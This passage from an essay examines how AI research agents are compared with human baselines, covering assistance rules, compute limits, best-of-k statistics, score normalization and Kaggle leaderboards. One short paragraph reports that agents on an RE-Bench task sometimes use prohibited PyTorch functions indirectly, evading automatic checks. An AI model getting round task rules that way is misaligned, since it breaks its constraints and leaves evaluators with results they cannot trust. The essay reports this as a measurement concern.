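The most informative remedy is to have one person do several different tasks in the same codebase, since someone repeating a task already knows the answer. If her first task takes four hours and later ones of similar difficulty take one, the evaluator has measured how much time onboarding adds and can compare the agent with either a new hire or an established employee. Varying the task order between baseliners keeps an easy final task from looking like learning. Agents normally start each attempt with no memory of the last one, so a fair comparison with an employee would let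 the agent keep notes between tasks.

### What the agent may already have read

The agent may also be the one with prior knowledge. Becker and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which AI made developers 56% faster at writing a very basic web server. They argue that models have probably seen many similar programs in training, which may unfairly favour AI over people.

Some of this knowledge is a real ability. A model that has read thousands of ML papers will use that reading on every new task, as an experienced researcher does, so an evaluator has no reason to remove it. Memory of a particular solution is different because it won't help with the next problem. With public code, a model may also have read the whole project, including its later fixes, and so know the code better than any newcomer. A good result there may not carry over to a laboratory's private code, which is new to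 both the agent and the newcomer but familiar to the staff.

Rules about what an agent may look up, such as PaperBench's blacklist, don't remove what the model learned in training. Kwa and colleagues keep most of their tasks private to reduce the chance that models train on them, and used recent internal issues for the comparison with maintainers. Fresh or private tasks allow a fair comparison between an agent and people who also haven't seen the solution. But those people may still not know the code, so an evaluator who wants to compare an agent with a laboratory's own staff needs both private tasks and people who already know the code the tasks come from.

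## Rules on AI assistants, internet access and compute

A person and an agent may know the same amount about a task but work under different rules. The person may have an AI assistant, the internet may be open or blocked, and one side may have more compute. The rule on AI assistants matters most, because it determines whether the human baseline measures people working alone or people working with AI.

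### Three comparisons under one headline

Suppose an agent scores 50 points on a task, and a researcher scores 40 working alone and 60 with an AI assistant built on the same model as the agent. An evaluator could truthfully report that the agent beat an ML researcher by 10 points or lost to one by 10 points.

In a third design, the researcher and the agent each direct the same AI programmer, choosing the experiments while it writes all the code. If the researcher scores 58 and the agent scores 52, the gap reflects their choice of experiments and doesn't measure their coding ability.

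| Comparison | What it shows | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided person against agent | Whether the agent can do what people do by their own skill | METR's HCAST tasks |
| Person with AI assistants against agent | Whether the work would suffer if the person left and the AI carried on alone | AppSci-Bench, PaperBench |
| Person against agent, both directing the same AI programmer | Which of them makes better research decisions | TasteVal |

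Comparing AI with people who work without it is the natural choice for measuring AI ability in hours of human work, because those hours include no work done by AI. The comparison is less informative about replacing researchers at a company where almost everyone uses AI. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a developer's account of building the AI model of that name, analyzes task records from 56 participants. Of the 739 tasks with a clear answer about whether AI was used, 713 (96.5%) involved it. That figure counts any use, so it doesn't show how much of the work AI did.

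For such a company, the assisted comparison is more relevant but harder to interpret, because "AI allowed" can mean many things. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted research in mathematics and ML, distinguishes five levels of AI use, starting with none. At the fourth level, the person describes a task, reviews what the AI produces and assigns the next task. At the fifth, the AI runs a loop of experiments from a research plan while the person steers and audits. Someone working at the fifth level may contribute only a plan and some checks, so their score could mostly reflect the AI's work.

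METR's original time-horizon data mix unaided and AI-assisted people. HCAST baseliners could not use AI tools, but RE-Bench baseliners could, and Kwa and colleagues warn that this may have raised the human scores on RE-Bench. The average human score is also the pass mark, so if AI tools did raise the scores, agents had to meet a higher standard than unaided people would have set. If unaided people would have needed ten hours to reach that mark, an agent that passes gets credit for only an eight-hour task.

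None of these comparisons measures how much AI helps a researcher. METR's proposal for the expenditure horizon included only a hypothetical curve for people working with AI. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR says measuring the real curve would take a controlled experiment in which the same researchers work with and without AI.

### What "human" means in AppSci-Bench

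Each of the seven tasks in AppSci-Bench is to build an AI agent for a business, such as one that checks supplier invoices against contracts. The builder must first question a simulated customer, who gives details only when asked.

Two people attempted each task, and neither had written it. They had a soft limit of four hours and could use Claude Code with Opus 4.8, as well as a test that checked whether their work would run in the scoring system. The agent they were compared with was Opus 4.8 working alone in AppSci-Agent, software written for the benchmark, with a limit of three hours. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the agent's score is the average of three builds.

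| What the finished system does | Higher human score | Lower human score | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks invoices | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Turns customer calls into records | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Finds policy violations in documents | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Makes slides | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Serves airline customers | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Answers questions from customer data | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
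| Serves bank customers | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

Across all 14 attempts, people averaged 0.58, slightly above the agent's 0.54. That gap is about a quarter of the average gap between the two people on the same task, so different participants could easily have reversed it.

"Human" here means a professional using Opus 4.8 as an assistant. The agent also used Opus 4.8, so the result doesn't show how it compares with people who don't use AI. The result comes closer to measuring what a person adds to Opus 4.8. People added a lot on invoices and policy violations, and little or nothing on several other tasks.

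Even that reading is uncertain, because the people worked in Claude Code while the model they were compared with ran in AppSci-Agent. Some of the people's lead may come from Claude Code, since Opus 5, a newer model, scored 59.1% by itself there but 44.7% in AppSci-Agent. Both scores use a stricter measure that takes the lowest of three builds for each test case. *AppSci-Bench* also tested Opus 4.8 alone in Claude Code, which would be a better comparison, but it compares people only with AppSci-Agent.

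People were more persistent than the agent in asking questions. They typically sent the customer more than 20 messages and obtained 83% of the customer's requirements, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8. When the evaluators gave Opus 4.8 all the requirements at the start, its score on the stricter measure rose by 7 to 20 points, depending on the setting. The agent spent far less time than people did, with a median build time of about 13 minutes.

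### How a human baseline ages

A person's score with an AI assistant depends on when the attempt took place. In METR's pilot on a fine-tuning script, people worked about 1.8 times as fast with a newer model as with an older one. Rough estimates from METR's two trials with open-source developers suggest that a task that takes ten hours without AI would take 11.9 hours with the tools of early 2025 and 8.2 hours with those of the later study.

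RE-Bench dates from 2024, so its human experts had AI assistants from that year or earlier. They would probably score higher with current assistants, so a 2026 agent that beats their scores has beaten researchers with outdated tools. PaperBench's human scores, from early 2025, have the same weakness.

Unaided baselines should stay valid longer, since a person without AI probably works about as fast in 2026 as in 2024. Better software libraries and newly published methods help a little, while lack of practice at working without AI may slow people down. *Think Fast* (June 2026), a study of how well frontier models do tasks without writing out their reasoning, can therefore reasonably reuse human times from HCAST. Evaluators also have a strong financial reason to reuse old results, because people who have done a task already know the answer, and a rerun means paying the full cost of new baseliners.

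A hiring test at Anthropic shows how quickly scores can stop measuring human skill when people may use AI. The test asks applicants to make code run faster on a simulated AI chip. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* reports that more than 1,000 people have taken it since early 2024. More than half would have scored higher by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic keeps rewriting its hiring test because Claude keeps beating the applicants*. By May 2025, Claude Opus 4 outscored almost every applicant under the time limit, so Hume changed the test and allowed only two hours. Claude Opus 4.5 then matched the best applicants in two hours, though people could still beat it without a time limit.

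Once a model does better than most applicants, anyone allowed to use it can get roughly its score by delegating the whole task. A high score is then weak evidence of the person's own skill, and an agent may "match" AI-assisted people only because they delegated the work.

Evaluators can date a baseline so that readers can see when it has aged. Jaffe and Sherburn give their experts the "release date" of Opus 4.8, the model that wrote the experts' code, and use it to decide which models to compare with them directly. Naming the assistant and its version also dates an assisted baseline. AppSci-Bench reports both, whereas Kwa and colleagues say only that RE-Bench baseliners had "AI tools".

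### Enforcing a ban on AI

A baseline stays useful for longer if AI is banned, but the ban is hard to enforce on people working remotely. METR's screen recordings help, but they don't show a phone or a second computer. A reviewer may notice long stretches of correct code typed without a pause, and a short interview afterwards can show whether the person understands the solution. Supervising people in an office would make the ban easier to enforce, but it would exclude most of the specialists an evaluator wants.

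Bonuses increase the temptation to cheat. METR's pay scheme adds $200 for success on the four-hour task. Someone who thinks AI would raise their chance of success from 50% to 90% can expect to earn $80 more by using it against the rules, plus a better chance at the $400 prize for finishing first.

Undetected AI use by human participants makes agents look worse. If four people would each take eight hours unaided, the task counts as eight hours long. If one of them secretly uses AI and finishes in two, the geometric mean falls to 5.7 hours, and an agent that completes the task gets credit for a shorter task.

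Agents also break rules in ways that are hard to detect. One RE-Bench task prohibits certain functions of the programming framework PyTorch, but agents sometimes use them indirectly, which an automatic check can't catch. Kwa and colleagues say this did not meaningfully affect their results.

Even if nobody cheats, an AI ban changes who takes part. METR's later study, which covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. More developers than before said they would not want to do half their work without AI. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take him 20 by hand. Developers were also less likely to finish tasks when AI was barred, and one finished none of his AI-barred tasks.

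METR also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50 for this study. Based on interviews and surveys, METR believes the developers' reluctance came mainly from higher expectations of AI and partly from the lower pay. The data can't separate the two causes, because both changed at once.

Baseliners on a benchmark can't choose their tasks, but they can decline the job or quit, so those who accept a ban on AI assistants are probably the ones it hinders least. Some will be unusually fast without AI, which makes the agent look worse than it would against the profession as a whole. Others may have little interest in new tools and be behind in other ways, which makes the agent look better. Evaluators could check for this by asking baseliners how much they normally use AI and reporting the answers.

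METR is considering giving developers fixed tasks so that they can't withhold the ones they least want to do without AI. Another option is to have each developer work either always with AI or never, but METR expects this to worsen selection bias in who takes part. An evaluator who doubts that participants will obey a ban on AI can instead allow one named assistant and log its use. The resulting assisted baseline will become outdated, but readers will know what it measures.

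### Barred sites and published solutions

A ban on AI assistants is difficult to enforce when human participants have open internet access, because any browser can open a chatbot and search engines now show AI-written answers above their results. Blocking the internet for both humans and agents solves this problem but gives the agents an advantage, because models have memorized a great deal of technical documentation that people look up. Giving both an offline copy of the relevant documentation would reduce this advantage.

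When internet access is allowed, people and AI systems may find a solution online. PaperBench bars the original authors' code, and AppSci-Bench barred people from its own repository. But copies of a solution can appear on sites that aren't on any blocklist, and forum posts may give away the main idea. TasteVal allows web searches and relies on tasks written from scratch. Jaffe and Sherburn require that no solution exists online and that copying the answer to a similar problem doesn't earn a high score. Such tasks protect the comparison even without monitoring, provided they remain secret. However, each task takes about 30 hours of work to design and build, and outsiders can't check whether a secret task is fair.

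Restricting an agent's access is easier than restricting a person's. An agent's web requests pass through software that can log or refuse them, and AppSci-Bench keeps the scoring data out of every system the agent can reach while it builds. The only restriction on a remote worker may be an instruction not to look. The software checks still take human effort. AppSci-Bench's automatic search for leaked information flagged 348 passages, and human reviewers found that none was a real leak.

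### Processors, parallel runs and paid services

Compute allowances in GPU-hours are equal only if both sides use the same type of GPU. A GPU that is twice as fast can run twice as many experiments in the same number of hours, so the faster A100s used in some PaperBench attempts gave those participants an advantage.

The number of experiments that can run at once also matters. Eight GPU-hours is enough for eight one-hour experiments, run either one after another on one GPU or all at once on eight. Running them all at once takes one hour instead of eight, but the researcher can't use the result of one experiment to choose the next. An agent can write eight programs quickly, while a person may need most of a day, so parallel GPUs are likely to help the agent more.

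TasteVal allows one H100 GPU and one experiment at a time. It counts every minute in which the GPU shows any activity, so a minute of a badly written program that uses 5% of the GPU counts as much as a minute of one that uses all of it.

Paid services can provide extra computing power that a GPU-hour limit doesn't cover. On the web-text task described earlier, researchers may use existing models to rate pages. Running such a model on the H100 counts toward the limit, but a commercial service would rate the same pages on its own processors. Evaluators therefore need to limit spending as well, or forbid outside services.

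The cost of AI models can also differ between people and agents. When Opus 4.8 worked alone on AppSci-Bench, Claude Code used about three times as many tokens per build as AppSci-Agent, so people with Claude Code may have had more AI computation available than the agent did. TasteVal doesn't limit how many tokens a model uses for thinking. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, it needed about 1.4 times less computing power to reach the same result, though the margin of error includes no improvement. The total cost was 53% higher.

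### The processor at night

An equal allowance of processor time can still favour the agent, because it can work overnight. Suppose each side gets one processor from Monday at 9 a.m. to Saturday at 9 a.m., and every experiment takes two hours. The agent starts a new experiment as soon as the last one ends and completes about 60. A person who works from nine to five can run four during the day and leave one running overnight, completing 25. She could also reach 60 by queuing eight experiments each night, but she would have to choose all eight before seeing any of their results. If she can't use the processor outside office hours, she completes only 20.

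A cap on GPU-hours removes most of this advantage. With 40 GPU-hours, a person and a model can each run only 20 experiments, which fit into five working days if the person prepares each experiment while the previous one runs. TasteVal combines this cap with a wall-clock limit of 120 hours. No person reached the time limit, and only 1.3% of model runs did.

TasteVal may have counted time differently for people and models, however. The median model run took 48 hours from start to finish, while the median person worked 67 hours. Working 67 hours in five consecutive days would mean more than 13 hours a day, so TasteVal probably counted only working hours for people. If so, people could leave an experiment running overnight without using up their 120 hours, while agents used up time during every experiment.

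## Which human score the agent is compared with

When several people attempt a task, the evaluator has to choose or calculate one human score to compare with the agent's. This choice can determine whether the agent outperforms the human baseline. If ten experts average 50 points and the best of them scores 73, an agent with 60 points scores above their average but below the best expert.

### Six possible yardsticks

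| Human score | What an agent that beats it has shown |
|---|---|
| Mean of all attempts | It does better than these people do on average |
| Median, the middle score | It does better than at least half of them |
| A percentile, such as the 90th | It does better than nine in ten of them |
| Best of k, the top score among k people | It does better than a group of k that keeps only its best result |
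| Best person on each task, averaged over tasks | It does better than a group in which the right person always gets the job |
| Strong reference solution | It does better than a known good answer, whoever produced it |

The mean and the median differ most when one person scores very low. If people score 60, 50 and 20, an agent that scores 48 beats their mean but not their median. Estimating a percentile takes far more people than most evaluators can afford, so percentiles usually come from competition leaderboards.

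The same result can support opposite conclusions, depending on which human score the agent is compared with. The *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes a data-science competition with 29 teams in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, would have come 14th, close to the median team but well short of the top teams.

Some median human scores reflect better-than-typical performance because they leave out people who didn't finish the task. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions, compares AI systems with the median number of moves among players who completed each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that only 2 of 12 players finished one of the public games, so the median for that game's last level is based on only the top sixth of those tested.

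Human reference solutions are harder to match on some tasks than on others. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) compared agents with the state-of-the-art human result ("Human SOTA") on each of six ML tasks. Of 72 combinations of agent, setup and task, 10 reached it, 8 of them on the same task. Agents may be unusually good at that task, or its human result may be easier to beat than those for the other five.

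The label "human" can also cover different kinds of scores. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) divides scores by a "human best". For some tasks this is the top score on Kaggle, a site that hosts ML competitions, and for others it is the best published result. For Blotto, a strategy game, the value of 0.500 comes from the task's specification, so it may not reflect how any person played. The paper lists the source of every value, so readers can see these differences.

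### What taking the best does

The best of several scores is usually well above the average, even if nobody in the group is exceptional. If scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of k people is

μ + c·σ, where c = k ∫ x · Φ(x)^(k−1) · φ(x) dx.

Here x is the top score, measured in standard deviations from the mean. The density φ(x) describes how likely one person is to score x, Φ(x)^(k−1) is the chance that the other k − 1 people all score less, and the factor k appears because any of the k people could have the top score. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general formula. Because c depends only on k, *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains, the same values work for any mean and standard deviation.

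The table uses a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15. Its last column covers pass-or-fail tasks. If each person succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k people succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| People | c | Expected best score | Chance that all of them score below 60 | Chance that at least one passes, if p is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 58 | 56% | 75% |
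| 3 | 0.85 | 63 | 42% | 87.5% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 73 | 5% | 99.9% |

An agent that scores 60 probably beats the best of two experts and probably loses to the best of three, even though the experts are equally good in both cases. Every task should therefore have the same number of baseliners. If two people attempt one task and four attempt another, the expected best score is 58 on the first and 65 on the second.

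A standard deviation of 15 points out of 100 is realistic. In *AppSci-Bench*, the two people's scores on each task differed by an average of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected gap between two people is about 1.12 standard deviations, so the standard deviation was about 0.15.

The pass-or-fail formula assumes that every task is equally hard, and it exaggerates the gain when tasks differ. Suppose people pass half the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Their average success rate is 50%, so the formula gives 87.5% for the best of three attempts. The actual rate is 64%, the average of 99.9% on the easy tasks and 27% on the hard ones.

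A mathematics competition shows the same effect. In Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, eight teams of strong students and specialists attempted 23 very hard problems, and the average team solved 19%. If all the problems were equally hard, the formula predicts that 81% would be solved by at least one team, but the actual figure was about 35%.

### The expert nobody has met

Averaging the best human score on each task gives the score of a composite expert, who may be better than any real person. Suppose three people and an agent each attempt three tasks, and each person gets the best human score on a different task. The agent could then have a higher average than any of the three people and still score below the composite.

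| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 90 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Second person | 50 | 85 | 40 | 58 |
| Third person | 45 | 50 | 80 | 58 |
| Composite expert | 90 | 85 | 80 | 85 |
| Agent | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The agent's overall score is at least 10 points higher than any one person's, but it scores below the composite on every task. PaperBench and TasteVal both compare agents with the best human attempt on each task. Different people attempted different tasks in both, so readers can't tell from the published scores how any one person would have done on the whole set.

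Readers can easily mistake a composite score for one person's score. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* examines the 100% that a leaderboard gave for people on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles. That score means that at least two of the nine or ten people who tried each puzzle solved at least part of it. The designers required this before accepting a puzzle, so the composite was bound to reach 100%. The post estimates that the average participant solved 53% or fewer of the puzzles used to score models. The 98% on the previous version's leaderboard, by contrast, was one person's score.

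A composite score is still useful when individual teams lack some of the needed expertise. Epoch AI points out that none of its eight teams had experts in all four specialist subjects, so the average team's 19% understates what a well-staffed team could do. Pooling the teams' results corrects this but gives people eight tries at each problem, while the model gets one. Epoch AI estimates that a fair human score is between 20% and 30%. This range includes the 22% scored by o4-mini, a leading model at the time.

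AI companies resemble the composite expert in giving each job to a suitable specialist, but a manager chooses the specialist before the work starts, while the evaluator picks the top scorer afterwards. To represent a team of specialists, an evaluator could name one person for each task in advance, based on past work, and use whatever score that person gets.

### Giving the agent several tries too

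A best-of-three human score should be compared with the best of three agent runs, but PaperBench compared it with the agent's average. An agent's best run can score far above its average because scores often vary widely between runs. On one ML research task in *ResearchGym* (2026), agents averaged 30.75 points and the best of three runs scored 80.4. On another, the average was 580 and the best was 1,407. Both gaps are about what one good run and two poor ones would produce, so a human score of 60 on the first task would be well above the typical run but below the best one.

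Equal numbers of tries may still be unfair to agents, because agents can be much cheaper than people. On PaperBench, the cost of three 48-hour human attempts would pay for about 200 runs of Codex. An agent that averages 40 points with a standard deviation of 10 has an expected best score of 48 over three runs and about 67 over 200. The second score is higher than the 63 expected from the best of three people who average 50. In a note on ways to measure capability, METR treats picking the best of many runs as one legitimate way to use an agent, and recommends counting all costs on both sides, including experiments.

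The operator must be able to tell which run is best. If an evaluator picks the winner by its score on the hidden test, the agent gets help it wouldn't have in real use. Picking by a validation score avoids this, but many research results have no such score. METR cites a study which found that, without an automatic check, common methods of choosing among a model's answers stopped giving better results after several hundred samples.

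Extra runs also bring diminishing returns, because an agent tends to fail on the same tasks every time. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that GPT-5, a 2025 model, solved 29% of the problems with one try per problem, 35% with two, 43% with eight and 46% with 32. If all the problems had been equally hard, eight tries would have solved 94%. These scores are long out of date, but the shrinking gains are a reason to doubt any estimate for 200 runs based only on the bell curve, including the 67 above.

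### Winners are partly lucky

Somebody who comes top of a group probably had both skill and luck, perhaps because her first idea happened to work. If r is the share of the variation in scores that comes from skill, the winner's expected score on another task of the same kind is

μ + r·c·σ.

With the numbers above and r = 0.5, the best of three people scores 63 on the first task but would be expected to score only 56 on the next. An agent that averages 60 over many runs would lose the published comparison to that person, even though it would usually outperform them.

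For two tasks of the same kind, r is also the correlation between people's scores on them, so it determines how often the same person wins both. According to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a correlation of 0.5 gives the winner of a two-person contest a two-thirds chance of winning again. In a group of ten, the correlation would have to be about 0.78 for the winner to have an even chance of winning again.

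Since the winner can't usefully repeat a task, evaluators can pick the person who scores best on one set of tasks and use her scores on another set. Rerunning the winning program with new random seeds is easier, but it corrects only for luck in training the model, not for luck in having a good idea.

### Where 0 and 1 lie

Raw scores come in different units, such as minutes or prediction error, so evaluators rescale them before averaging over tasks. The usual normalized score is

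s = (y − y₀) / (y₁ − y₀),

where y is the raw score, y₀ is the score of a weak solution and y₁ is the score of a strong one. Jaffe and Sherburn, for instance, put 0 at a deliberately naive submission and 1 at the best expert's.

These two points can decide whether the agent beats the human experts. Suppose an agent scores 60 on one task and 80 on another. On the same tasks, the starting code scores 10 and 70, the average expert 35 and 80, and the best expert 50 and 90.

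| Score set to 0 | Score set to 1 | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A raw score of zero | Best expert | 1.20 | 0.89 | 1.04 |
| Starting code | Best expert | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Starting code | Average expert | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

The agent is slightly ahead of the best experts in the first row and clearly behind them in the second, though only the zero point differs between the rows. Starting from a raw score of zero gives the agent credit for the 70 points that the starting code already had on the second task. *ResearchGym* has a real example of a generous zero point. Many of its agents' best runs had normalized scores above 0.9 but did worse than the baseline method, whose code the agents had from the beginning and could have submitted unchanged for a higher score.

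If experts barely improve on the starting code for a task, the score's denominator is tiny, so a small gain by the agent can outweigh its results on all the other tasks. An agent that scores 10 on one such task and 0.3 on nine others averages 1.27, which looks superhuman. *ARC-AGI-3* limits this effect by capping the score on any level at 115% of the human baseline. It also squares the ratio of human to AI moves, so an AI system that takes twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25% on that level.

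A geometric mean reduces the effect of one very high score but increases the effect of very low ones, and a single zero makes the whole average zero. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore score a task as 0.01 if none of the model's runs beats the naive submission. With eight tasks, a model that equals the experts on seven and fails the eighth gets 0.56. If the minimum were 0.1, it would get 0.75, so evaluators should show how much their averages depend on the minimum they choose.

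### Error margins for people

Evaluators often give a margin of error for the agent and treat the human number as exact. With three people and a standard deviation of 15, the standard error of the human average is 15/√3, or 8.7 points. Six agent runs with the same spread have a standard error of 6.1. The error of the difference combines the two:

√(8.7² + 6.1²) = 10.6.

An agent that leads the average expert by 10 points is therefore less than one standard error ahead, and most researchers would want about two. Running the agent a hundred times would reduce its own standard error to 1.5 points, but the standard error of the difference would still be 8.8. Reducing that further would require more human experts. With about ten experts and a hundred agent runs, a 10-point lead would be about two standard errors.

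Two or three scores also give little information about how much experts differ on a task, so the evaluator has to pool the tasks to estimate the spread. For *AppSci-Bench*, a standard deviation of 0.15 over 14 human attempts gives a standard error of 0.04, which doesn't include variation between the agent's runs. People's average lead over the agent was also 0.04. Tasks that were hard for people were mostly hard for the agent too (correlation about 0.81). Evaluators should therefore calculate the gap on each task and average the gaps, which removes much of the variation in difficulty.

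When few people take part, the best score is even less certain than the mean. With three people, the standard deviation is about 11 points for the best score and 8.7 for the mean.

A common way to calculate the margin is the bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times and recalculates the result each time. To include the human uncertainty, it should redraw the people as well as the agent's runs and the tasks. This works tolerably for an average but badly for the best of a few, because a redrawn group can never include anyone better than the best person tested, so the human score can fall but never rise. With two people, a quarter of the redrawn groups contain only the weaker one. Simulating new groups of experts from the estimated mean and spread, and picking the best from each, works better.

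### Average or best for research?

If the concern is that agents will advance the state of the art, the best human result is the more relevant standard, because research rewards the best attempt more than most work does. If ten engineers independently try to make a training program faster, their laboratory keeps the fastest version, so in the running example it gets a result that scores 73 points rather than 50. The best score also isn't lowered by people who gave up or lacked the right background, so the evaluator doesn't have to judge who they were.

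Laboratories rarely give ten people the same job and keep the best result, since they gain more by dividing the work. The best score also depends heavily on chance and on how many people the evaluator could afford to test. ARC Prize originally compared AI systems with the second-best player on each level. It switched to the median partly because an unlucky early move could put that standard out of reach, however well someone played afterwards. To support a claim that an agent could do a typical researcher's work, it is better to compare the average of the agent's runs with the average of all serious human attempts. The human average doesn't systematically rise with the number of people tested, and its margin of error is easier to calculate than that of the best score.

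Claims about the state of the art should compare the best human attempt with the best agent result achievable on the same budget, selected without looking at the hidden test. METR describes an alternative to picking a single human score, which is to measure what people achieve at every level of spending and find how much a person would have to spend to match the agent. This uses more of the evidence than a single pass mark does, but it takes more work because it requires measuring human performance at many budgets.

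## Historical records used as the human baseline

Evaluators can get a human baseline without hiring anyone. People have already entered ML competitions, published papers and set public records, so an evaluator can give an agent the same problem and compare its result with theirs. Historical results are cheap to use and can cover thousands of people, but they weren't recorded to test AI, so they often lack facts that a trial would collect, such as how many hours the work took.

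### Kaggle medals and the beat ratio

Kaggle contests supply training data and a scoring rule, and rank entrants by how well their models predict hidden data. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turns 75 finished contests into a benchmark for agents. An agent gets a contest's description and data, one GPU and 24 hours to train a model and submit predictions. Chan and colleagues score the predictions, find where they would have placed on the contest's final leaderboard, and award medals using Kaggle's cutoffs, which depend on the number of teams.

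| Teams in the contest | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus one per 500 teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus one per 500 teams |

The benchmark's main score is the share of contests in which the agent wins any medal. Chan and colleagues intend a given medal to reflect a similar achievement in every contest, but the medal rules only roughly ensure this. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), which uses ten of the contests, lists one on detecting insults with 50 teams and one on recognizing icebergs with 3,330. Bronze requires finishing 20th or better in the first and 333rd or better in the second, so the agent must beat 60% of the teams in the first and 90% in the second. A small contest can also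 account for most of the gold medals. When *MLE-World* (2026) tested agents on 17 tasks, the insults contest produced more than half of all the golds and 12 tasks produced none.

The same results can therefore make an agent look strong or weak, depending on the measure. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model that Chan and colleagues tested, averaged seven gold medals, more than the five required to become a Kaggle Grandmaster. But it won a medal of any kind in only 16.9% of contests and beat the median team in 29.4%.

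*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that doesn't depend on medals, the "beat ratio", which is the percentage of human entrants on the leaderboard that the agent outperforms. An agent that would place 301st in a field of 1,000 people beats 700 of them, a ratio of 70%. *AutoMind* (2025), which describes a system for automated data science, reports average ratios of 38.7% and 41.2% with two different models.

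An average beat ratio doesn't show how consistent an agent is. An agent that beats 95% of entrants in half the contests and 5% in the rest averages 50% and wins many medals. Another that beats 55% every time has a higher ratio and passes the median in every contest, but wins no medals in large ones. The ratio can also exaggerate small differences where entrants' scores are close together. *MLE-World* notes that in one text-processing contest, raising accuracy from 0.964 to 0.990 lifts an entry from the 6th percentile to the 47th.

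### Who the entrants were

A leaderboard shows a team's name and score but not its members' qualifications or how many hours they worked. The work behind an entry can range from one person's evening to a whole team's summer. Chan and colleagues say that contestants often have weeks or months. Some have much less time. In a 2019 contest on predicting magnetic interactions in molecules, people could enter, and teams could merge, until a week before the final deadline.

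People who try one idea and leave also stay on the leaderboard, so the median and the beat ratio are weak standards. Suppose a contest has 1,000 entrants, and the 400 lowest scores come from people who submitted once and gave up. An agent that would place 501st has a beat ratio of 50%, but it has beaten only 100 of the 600 people who kept working, or about 17%. The gold-medal line is a better standard because reaching it takes real effort.

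*The FM Agent* (2025) reports that its system scored above the median in 51.56% of contests and suggests that the system can outdo "the majority of human machine learning researchers" on specific, complex tasks. The result doesn't support this, because by definition a typical entrant also finishes above the median about half the time, and a leaderboard can't show how many entrants were researchers.

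The choice of contests also matters. The company Weco AI claimed that its agent beat more than half of human competitors on a set of Kaggle contests. Chan and colleagues found that the models available at the time would have passed the median in only about 10% of the contests they used.

### Old contests and new test data

Agents have some disadvantages against Kaggle entrants. They get a day instead of weeks, and they learn only whether their file is valid, while entrants can often submit up to five times a day and see a score on part of the hidden data each time. Agents must therefore rely on tests they run themselves, and Zheng and colleagues found that such tests picked the better of two solutions only 72.2% of the time.

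The agents have newer tools than many of the human entrants had. A 2013 contest on recognizing birds from sound recordings came four years before the transformer, so its entrants had nothing like today's pretrained models. Chan and colleagues estimate that an experienced engineer today could produce a sensible solution to 22 of the 75 contests in under two hours, not counting training time. o1-preview won medals in 34.3% of those and in about 9% of the harder ones. The models of 2024 won medals on contests from 2013 to 2022 but struggled on later ones. Chan and colleagues point out that the later contests are often harder, though the people in them also had better tools.

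The agents don't take quite the same test as the people did. Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret, so Chan and colleagues usually set aside 10% of the original training data as a new test. For a contest on reading ancient scrolls, they used one of the three training samples. They checked that sample submissions score similarly on the old and new tests, but they concede in their presentation slides that comparisons with the human baselines are "not apples-to-apples".

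Medals won on MLE-bench may differ widely from those won on the real Kaggle leaderboards. *KompeteAI* (2025) compared the two and found that an agent running on o1-preview won medals in 27% of contests on MLE-bench, 13% on Kaggle, and 7% on both. About three-quarters of its MLE-bench medals were therefore in contests where it won none on Kaggle, and nearly half of its Kaggle medals were in contests where it won none on MLE-bench. The benchmark awards medals generously and is a noisy guide to which contests an agent would do well in.

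Contest winners often publish their solutions, which a model may have seen in training. Chan and colleagues tested whether this affected GPT-4o. They found no link between the model's familiarity with a contest's web pages and its performance, and its medal rate hardly changed, from 8.5% to 8.4%, when they rewrote the descriptions to disguise the contests. This is fairly good evidence that earlier exposure did not inflate GPT-4o's results, but the finding may not hold for later models, which may have seen more of this material and remembered it better.

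To keep models from relying on memorized solutions, *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) uses only contests that opened after the models' training data ended, and it switches off internet access. It scores models only against one another, so it has no human baseline. Evaluators could compare agents with the human leaderboards of such contests, but they would need new contests for every generation of models.

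Agents now do far better on the original 75 contests. *Pro$^2$ Agent* (2026) reports medals in 76.0% of them and scores above the median in 84.0%, using up to 48 hours and a faster GPU for each. That is 57 medals, and by late 2024 only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different contests. Those nine competed against live rivals with the tools of the day, so the result doesn't show that the agent matches them. It does show that agents can now build a strong model for most well-defined prediction problems without help, though some doubt remains because it comes from a single run on contests whose solutions have been public for years.

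### Published papers

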